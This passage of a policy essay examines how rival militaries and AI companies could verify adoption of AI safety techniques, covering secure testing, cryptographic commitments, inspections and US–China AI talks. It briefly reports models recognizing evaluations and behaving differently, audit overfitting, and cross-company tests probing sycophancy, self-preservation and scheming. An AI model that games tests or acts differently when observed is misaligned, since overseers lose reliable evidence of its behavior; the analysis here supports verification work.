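B would worry most about revealing when its drones fail. Even if A learns only whether the drones passed each test, 20 results could in principle single out one set of conditions among about a million. B could limit the number of tests or ask the neutral institute to report only an overall score, though the institute would still know the details. A also has to keep its test situations secret, because B could train its drones on them if it saw them in advance.

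Baker and colleagues describe a way to protect both secrets. A would supply and operate the computers that run the test, so it could trust the result. B would control the surrounding building, block radio signals, search people for storage devices as they left, and let out only the agreed result. Parts of this approach already exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined, using security features built into chips. But the partners all wanted the pilot to work, which made it much easier than a test between rival militaries would be.

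A secure test can also measure the wrong thing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that the science of AI evaluation is still young, so many important properties may remain hard to verify even if the security problems are solved. The test material also has to be new to B. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a model can score over 99 percent on a known audit set but under 30 percent on new examples of the same kind.

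Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that, given a random test transcript and a random real one, 12 models ranked the test transcript as more test-like about 76 to 89 percent of the time. Recognizing a test does not always change a model's behavior, but it can make a good result hard to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

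### How much a passed test proves

The value of a pass as evidence depends on how often rivals that have not adopted the technique would also pass. Suppose adopters pass the test 90 percent of the time, non-adopters pass 20 percent of the time, and A initially puts the chance that B has adopted the technique at 50 percent. Of 100 such rivals, 45 of the 50 adopters would pass, and so would 10 of the 50 non-adopters. A pass would therefore raise A's confidence that B has adopted the technique to 45 in 55, or about 82 percent.

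The table shows A's confidence after different results.

| Result | Non-adopters pass 20% of the time | Non-adopters pass 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 82% | 60% |
| Two independent passes | 95% | 69% |
| One failure | 11% | 20% |

When non-adopters pass 60 percent of the time, A needs four independent passes to be as confident as it would be after one pass of the better test, and eight to be 95 percent confident. A failure is still quite informative because adopters rarely fail either test, so even an easy test can help catch a rival that has done nothing.

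The passes also have to be independent. Suppose a non-adopter that fools the better test once has an 80 percent chance of fooling it again, perhaps by using the same specially prepared drone. A second pass then raises A's confidence only from 82 to 84 percent. A would learn more by changing the situations, the testers and, if possible, the individual drones.

### Tying the tested model to the deployed one

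B might pass every test with a model that it never puts in its drones. A cryptographic commitment makes this substitution detectable. Before the test, B runs the model's weights and a random number through a function that produces a short code, and gives A the code. The code reveals nothing about the weights, and B cannot feasibly find a different model that fits it, so B cannot swap models if it later has to show that the one in a drone matches the code. Luck and colleagues call this the standard tool for this purpose, and it exposes very little beyond how often B changes its model.

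The difficulty is getting a trustworthy reading from the drone. B also needs a new commitment after every update, since even a small change to the weights produces a different code. A name such as "version 3" is not enough because, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out, a safety claim applies to a particular configuration, which a model's name may not identify. For a drone, the configuration would also include the software around the model, because a programmer could make the drone ignore a stop order without changing the weights.

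Secure hardware could provide the reading. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a procedure in which the hardware computes a code from the weights, combines it with a number used only once, and signs the result with a secret key. A would check the signature and compare the code with the one from the test. If A chooses a new number each time, B cannot reuse an old answer. The weights stay private, but if every drone had to sign, A could count B's fleet and perhaps learn when the drones were active.

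Developers have built working versions of this for cooperative settings. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports a prototype that ran safety benchmarks inside secure hardware and produced the expected results. Running them this way cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI.

Security is a bigger problem than cost, because B would physically possess the hardware. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Rivals also have to agree on who makes the chip. A would not trust one from B, and B would fear that one from A contained a hidden switch, as Pakistan feared about American locks.

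A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusting a chip. It lets B prove that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input, or that a training step followed an agreed procedure, without revealing the weights or the training data. It probably exposes fewer secrets than any of the other checks, though A would still learn whatever the agreed statement contains, such as the drones' score.

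It is also slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. Proving one step of a light form of retraining takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At three minutes a step, B would need about 50 hours to prove a run of 1,000 steps. That might be acceptable once a year, and a drone's model may be much smaller, but B could not produce such proofs while a drone was deciding whether to stop. One company claims far higher speeds in a blog post, which has not been peer reviewed.

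Proofs that require less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that very probably detects a provider who commits to one model and runs another, including a version with its safety training removed, but is not guaranteed to detect every other way of cheating. Even a full proof covers only a computation, so it could establish that B's committed model stops in A's scenario, but not that the drones at the border run that model.

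### Records and interviews

Inspectors could also ask B for training logs, version histories, test reports and maintenance orders, and check whether these records agree. For example, a training log from March should match a new software version in April and an order to install it in May. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists similar checks, though to catch forbidden research, including record-keeping with disclosure on request and full-time auditors inside important organizations. The United States has kept similar inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

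This requires no new technology, but the records would expose a great deal, including the drones' past faults and where B keeps the drones. B could also forge the records. Inspectors could check them against the drones if they had a trustworthy way to read the drones' software. If B has secretly dropped the technique from a fifth of a large fleet, an inspector who checks ten drones picked at random, not by B, has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one without it.

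A's inspectors could also interview several of B's engineers separately, asking how they applied the method, what went wrong and how they fixed it. There is a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. A's own engineers know from experience which steps cause trouble, and someone who had only read the instructions would probably struggle to describe those problems convincingly. Tacit knowledge makes a technique hard to share, but it may also help inspectors detect a false claim to have used it.

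Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple to arrange but are unsure how well they work, because staff may be able to lie undetected. They are more confident when many people would have to keep the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, but a dozen people might be enough to retrain a drone. Interviews would also show A who works on B's weapons, which would help A's intelligence services recruit those people. B could reduce this risk by attending the interviews, but its engineers would then be less likely to admit they had abandoned the method.

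Whistleblowers could fill this gap in a commercial setting, where a government can protect and reward them. In a military setting, an engineer who told A that B's drones no longer had the safety training would be revealing a weakness to a possible enemy, and B might treat this as treason.

### Why computing power is easier to check

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns how much computing power a state uses. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains why this is comparatively easy to monitor. Training the most advanced models takes huge, expensive data centers and a regular supply of chips, and only one to three companies perform many of the steps in making those chips. Inspectors can count the chips and use power meters to help estimate how heavily the chips are used. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes how an agreement could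 set a threshold and require checks on all computing power above it.

Adopting a technique leaves no comparable physical trace. A drone trained to obey stop orders looks the same as one without this training and uses about as much power. The training may also need few chips. Scher cites an estimate that developers created about half of the new methods behind two leading models with less computing power than eight advanced chips provide. Baker and colleagues limit most of their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for months, but acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

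*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what goes in and out of a group of AI chips when there is no processor that both sides trust. Such a record would give A evidence of how B used its chips, but even if it were complete, A would still have to work out whether B had adopted the technique properly.

Adoption is in one respect easier to verify than a promise not to train a dangerous model. A state that makes such a promise has to show that it has no hidden data center, whereas a state that has adopted a technique only has to show that it did so. Baker and colleagues note that some of their checks become unnecessary when a state wants to prove only a positive claim of this kind. B can therefore show fairly easily that one drone has the training. If A wants assurance about the whole fleet, however, B again has to prove that it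 is hiding nothing, in this case drones without the training.

### Classified military systems

Nuclear inspectors could sometimes settle a question with an instrument. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, without needing to see the warhead designs. Similarly, American and Soviet scientists in the Joint Verification Experiment could measure an explosion without learning everything about the bomb.

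No known measurement does this for a trained model. Fujimoto and Benz consider tools for examining a model's internals too immature to provide evidence that experts would generally accept. A therefore has to rely on the drone's behavior or on B's account of how it trained the drone, and B has good military reasons to keep both secret.

B may not admit that a system exists. Even if B admits it, the drones may run their software on board, away from any data center that A could monitor. In a war, B might also change the software every few days, just when A would most want the drones to obey and B would be least willing to let inspectors in. Only a few people may know what the latest version contains. Nuclear history is discouraging, since outsiders still do not know whether China fitted permissive action links to its warheads.

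A rival's intentions can change as well as its software. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a state's aims may shift when its leaders are replaced or change their minds, so a signal that was honest when sent may later be misleading. A new defense minister in B could remove the technique to make the drones react faster, and A would not learn of this from a check it had carried out the year before.

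A could ask to test something less secret, such as an older drone that uses similar software. A successful test would show that B's engineers can make the technique work, but A would have to infer from B's interests whether B also uses it in the more secret weapon. A can be fairly confident that it does if the technique protects B's own commanders from an unreliable weapon. A can be less confident if the technique slows the weapon down or makes it less aggressive, because B then has a reason to use it only for the demonstration.

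### Whether to wait for reliable checks

Researchers who study limits on AI come closest to making a case for waiting. Baker and colleagues think that rival states may cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance, since a state that restrains itself alone could fall behind. Scher and Thiergart argue that verification must support any agreement about such a high-stakes technology, and that good verification methods could help bring agreements about, as they have in the past. On this view, A would be unwise to give away valuable techniques while it cannot know what B does with them.

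Waiting could take a long time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they examined need years of research, and the two militaries may deploy many unreliable systems in the meantime. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures instead. Belfield's proposed international agency would also work in stages, running evaluations and developing safeguards before monitoring compliance and trying out inspections.

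States might also develop checks for another purpose and later use them in an exchange. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that tools for enforcing export controls on chips could serve as a trial for wider agreements. These tools would be useful immediately, but a rival might be reluctant to accept them in a cooperative agreement if they had first been used to deny it chips. They would also mostly show where chips are and who uses them, which would reveal little about how a drone was trained.

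Much of this disagreement disappears once we consider how much A could lose. An agreement to limit AI can be dangerous if one side cheats undetected, but a disclosure that loses A little is worth making even if A can barely check what happens to it. When A could lose more, the decision can depend on how good the check is. In the earlier example, where A loses 3 by disclosing and gains 4 if B adopts the technique, A can expect to gain even if B shares nothing in return, provided the chance of adoption is above 75 percent. If B's record with one technique is a good guide to the next, a single pass on the better test justifies another such disclosure because it raises A's confidence to 82 percent, whereas two passes on the easier test raise it only to 69 percent.

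A also needs B's help to find out how good its test is. The 90 and 20 percent in the example are invented, and real figures would have to come from trials on systems like B's. This is a strong reason to do verification research early in the exchange. B could train 20 copies of a retired drone's model with the method and 20 without it, mix them up, and let A's engineers test them all. If 18 of the copies trained with the method passed and four of the others did, the results would match the example.

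With so few copies, though, the true pass rate for models without the training could plausibly be as high as 44 percent, in which case one pass would raise A's confidence only to 67 percent. B would also have no reason to cheat in such a trial, and if it had a good method of cheating, it would want to keep that method hidden. A should therefore expect its test to perform worse when B has something to conceal, and should limit its next disclosure accordingly.

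## Exchanges so far between AI companies and between the United States and China

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete for many of the same customers, each let the other test its models for dangerous behavior. The United States and China have not publicly done anything similar. Their governments have made promises, opened a dialogue and talked about sharing testing practices.

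### How two competing companies tested each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published their results in August 2025. Anthropic's account, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, covers OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already available to customers. Each company used the other's models through the developer API, and each relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interrupted the tests. Neither company shared model weights or training methods.

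Anthropic mostly used simulated situations to test whether the models would flatter users, help with misuse or act to preserve themselves. It found o3 at least as well aligned as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users excessively. OpenAI's tests covered jailbreaks, false statements, scheming and conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's. The Claude models handled such conflicts well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On some factual tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

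The scores are only a rough guide to which company's models were safer, because each company knew its own models and tests best. But both companies published results unflattering to themselves, which is some evidence of good faith.

The companies risked little by exchanging safety evidence and temporary access. Suppose a company loses 1 when a competitor publicizes its model's faults but gains 2 by learning about them. Its net loss, *k* in the earlier payoff table, is then −1, so it should welcome being tested even if the competitor refuses to be tested in return. The exercise therefore doesn't show that the companies overcame a temptation to receive evidence and access without providing them.

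Access is also easier to withdraw than knowledge. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut OpenAI off from Claude for breaking its terms of service, but would still allow access for safety tests. Anthropic could thus punish OpenAI and keep cooperating with it on safety testing.

The companies called the exercise a pilot, and neither seems to have published a second round. A single round can't show how either company would respond to a disappointing reply.

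### A pledge and a promise to match it

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

This is closer to Osgood's method than the 2025 tests were, because one side announced a step without waiting for an agreement and its competitor responded. But the response was another promise, and neither company will have kept its word until evaluators are working inside it with enough access to find serious faults and enough freedom to report them. It is unclear how much progress either has made.

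Even if both companies carry out their pledges in full, they may not exchange any alignment techniques. An evaluator inside Anthropic would produce evidence about Anthropic's models. OpenAI could use that evidence to improve its own models only if the evaluator published its methods or worked at both companies. An evaluator that worked at both would resemble the neutral institute considered earlier, and each company would worry about what the evaluator might tell the other.

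### Why the Geneva talks disappointed

The United States and China first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in Woodside, California, in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi Jinping seemed serious about an emergency channel at that meeting, and the American delegation went to Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended the Geneva talks said the Chinese delegates treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls.

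The delegations were also badly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes American technical experts facing a Chinese delegation that included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China appears to have valued the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas the White House and the State Department treated them as a specialized discussion of security and technology.

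A better-matched delegation would help only if the Chinese side wanted a technical discussion. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, believes Beijing was less convinced than Washington that AI would soon match human abilities in general, and so saw loss of control as an abstract risk. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China was uninterested or unaware of the risks. He points out that Chinese engineers follow American AI closely.

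If Sullivan is right, evidence of the danger should come before any proposal for dealing with it. Chinese nuclear experts, for example, took nuclear terrorism seriously only after several visits and workshops. Events in 2026 give this view some support. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in Washington and Beijing over Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, prompted new discussions of an emergency channel. But more evidence would not have helped if Remler is right that the Chinese delegates already understood the danger and preferred to talk about something else.

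### The nuclear understanding of November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Peru six months after the Geneva talks and reached their understanding on AI and nuclear weapons. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal," because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

The understanding between the United States and China, as described earlier, is that humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. If an AI system analyzed radar data and warned a president that missiles were approaching, the president would still decide whether to retaliate, as the narrower version requires. But using the system might violate the broader version, because the warning system is part of command and control.

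Neither government disclosed how its nuclear systems work, and neither could easily check that the other had kept its promise. The commitment required little change from governments that already intended to have people decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It may still have been useful, since it gave officials on each side something to cite if their own military later proposed automating that decision.

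Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but the administration showed little interest. In September 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) noted that more than two years had passed since the last official talks on AI. Xiao is deputy director of an international security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

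### The dialogue of 2026

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new AI dialogue. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. When the two presidents met in Washington later that month, their governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House promised another session by November.

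CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Attaching AI to the trade talks brought it to senior leaders and gave the two countries a regular forum for discussing it. But trade officials cannot judge whether a test for drones works, and they may be tempted to give up safety measures in exchange for concessions on tariffs or chips.

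In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He did not name a test or a model, or say who would receive the material. Both governments could meet this expectation by presenting documents that are already public.

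The Chinese side seems to have had different priorities. The commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), which spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators, set out three topics for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Negotiators would first define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to report them. The account also wanted to bring other countries into the discussion.

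These topics are compatible with Bessent's, since it is hard to compare test results without agreeing on what the tests should find. But testing methods are not on the Chinese list. If Washington began by sharing a testing manual, it might repeat its mistake of the 1990s, when it offered Chinese nuclear scientists help they did not particularly want.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for talks between the United States and China was to discuss how each country saw the risks of AI and what it could do about them at home. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI gave him more room to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

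Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would need to make its own companies report serious incidents before it could report them to the other. The same is true of other safety evidence, because a government cannot disclose a fault that a company has not told it about.

A government also needs people who can use what it receives. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" if agencies cannot evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize further work. If no Chinese agency is responsible for trying an American test, the test will probably go unused, even if the two presidents are on good terms.

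### Whether the November session took place

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave November 27 as the date of the next session and described online and in-person meetings to prepare the agenda. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published in the Chinese financial press three days before that date, still described the session as planned for November. It suggested that the two sides discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

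Neither government appears to have announced that the session took place, and there is no public evidence that either has given the other a testing method. They may have met quietly, as technical officials sometimes prefer. But an unannounced exchange cannot show other officials, legislators or allies that cooperation is possible.

Relations were also getting worse. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that in December Beijing accused Washington of "smearing" its business environment and called new American limits on renting advanced chips abroad "economic coercion." The two presidents still expected to meet in Miami that month, so a late session would not necessarily mean the dialogue had failed.

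### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about AI in war, which he called one of the trip's main achievements. Describing it in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then spoke of "major military actions" and of never launching a "major military operation" without a person involved.

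If the understanding covers every military decision, the air-defense system described at the beginning is not allowed to fire at a reconnaissance plane on its own. If it covers only major operations, launching a single missile might be too minor to count, even though it could start a war.

The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike recommended by a computer is involved, but probably has no time to check the recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. He also thought analysts lacked concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Officials could begin with a few such scenarios and decide what a human would have to do in each.

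The same VOA article reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's account but falls well short of confirming it, because the Xinhua article does not mention military operations and Xi's words could apply equally well to civilian AI such as chatbots.

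Trump gave yet another account of the result, telling reporters on November 20 that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. This was still a change in his public position, since he had been reluctant to add guardrails in September. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored.

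Promises without inspections can still be valuable, as Bush and Gorbachev showed in 1991. They announced which weapons they would withdraw, so each government knew what to look for. The requirements of the Shenzhen understanding are unclear, so even a Chinese general who wanted to comply would not know how.

### What each government suspects

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally view American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap." He was describing Chinese thinking from the outside, but Chinese commentators have expressed similar doubts. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported, state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. After Shenzhen, the Chinese economist Cui Fan said that the United States seemed to want joint management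 of risks while keeping its technological advantage. His comments appear in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which also quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins SI wins." ("SI" stands for "super intelligence," Trump's name for AI.)

Cui's description is hard to dispute because American officials say much the same thing. Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models. Whether such a policy amounts to a trap depends on what Washington proposes. A limit on the most advanced models would restrict American companies first if only they were close to it, while a limit on computing power might leave China permanently behind.

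An alignment technique sent without conditions should arouse less suspicion than either, since it leaves China free to build whatever it likes. Suspicion may return if the technique comes with a standard that Chinese models must meet. The United States could therefore send a test without a pass mark, in line with Osgood's rule against demanding a particular response. China might still check the software for a backdoor.

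Americans are suspicious too. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a better one's answers. It also said they deliberately removed safeguards in the process, but did not accuse Beijing of approving any of this. If the accusation is true, American officials have reason to expect that some Chinese developers would take the useful parts of a disclosure and discard the safety measures.

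Some in Washington also worry that China's stated focus on practical applications might conceal a secret program to build AI with general human abilities, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. But most insiders believe that Beijing's guidance to Chinese companies reflects its real aims, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The newspaper also described a common pattern in which China says it is behind, wins concessions and leaves American officials feeling cheated. The officials cite China's entry into the World Trade Organization and a cybersecurity agreement under President Obama as examples. This complicates any exchange between unequal partners. If China doesn't match an American disclosure, it may know less about controlling advanced models, or it may be exaggerating its weakness to avoid giving anything. American negotiators could ask for records of Chinese AI accidents instead,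 since China would find it harder to blame a refusal on a lack of knowledge.

Both sets of suspicions make it harder to win support at home. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May 2026 that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. By November the US president had publicly promised joint guardrails. This suggests that opposition to talks can fade quickly, but it is weak evidence that opposition to sharing techniques would too, since sharing them would require giving up more.

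### How the episodes compare with Osgood's rules

The table shows, for each episode, whether the parties announced it in advance, said exactly what they would do, and did it, and whether the other side could check this and responded. The last column separates promises from completed disclosures.

| Episode | Announced | Specific | Carried out | Checkable | Answered | Completed disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
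| Anthropic and OpenAI tests, 2025 | Apparently only afterwards | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes, in kind | Yes, test results |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes, if evaluators can report | Yes, with a promise | None known |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes, as a meeting | Yes, as a meeting | With complaints about export controls | None known |
| Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | Jointly | Fairly | Unclear | Hardly | Jointly | No |
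| Dialogue, September 2026 | Yes | Partly | One session held | Yes, as a meeting | Jointly | None known |
| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Yes, by Bessent | No | No public evidence | Yes, if material arrives | No public reply | None known |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Afterwards, by Bessent | No | Unclear | Hardly | Partly, in Xi's general remarks | No |

Osgood's rules fit the nuclear understanding and the 2026 dialogue poorly because both were joint decisions. Neither government went first, so neither has shown that it will take a risk to reassure the other.

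Bessent's statement on testing comes closest to announcing a unilateral initiative. He could turn it into one by naming a test, setting a date and delivering it even if China sent nothing. The United States would lose little by starting with a protocol for openly available models, and China could check within days that it worked. So far, Beijing has only an American official's expectation that both sides will share something, which gives it no particular reason to go first.

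George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested a different way to build trust. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, he said that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy. This follows the logic of starting small, but a small exchange about AI would be more informative, because buying soybeans reveals little about whether a government will use a safety technique or reciprocate when it receives one.

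### What companies can show about military rivals

The 2025 tests show that competitors can agree on access, examine each other's systems without receiving the weights, and publish the results. Such tests can also give a developer a second opinion on models it has already examined. Governments could copy these arrangements for civilian models. The United States and China could even test each other's openly available models without asking permission.

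Military systems are different mainly because exposing their faults does much more harm. Anthropic may lose customers if OpenAI finds a jailbreak, but it can repair the fault and is unlikely to be physically attacked. A state that reveals why its air-defense system fails may lose aircraft before it can repair the system. Suppose learning about the fault is still worth 2 to the state, but exposing it does 10 in harm. The net loss is 8, compared with a net gain of 1 in the company example, so the state would need a large benefit in return.

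Anthropic and OpenAI also share interests that armies may lack. A serious accident at one company could lead to regulation of both, so each has a commercial reason to want the other's models to be safe. They also operate under the same laws and can enforce a contract in court. Two rival armies both want to avoid accidental war, but no court could make either pay damages for misusing what the other disclosed.

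The tests also provide little evidence of adoption. Each company learned about faults in models it had already released, but it may not have changed how it trained the next ones. Testing later models would give better evidence, but it would not show whether the companies would cooperate over systems they keep secret, which is the closest commercial equivalent to what military rivals would have to do.
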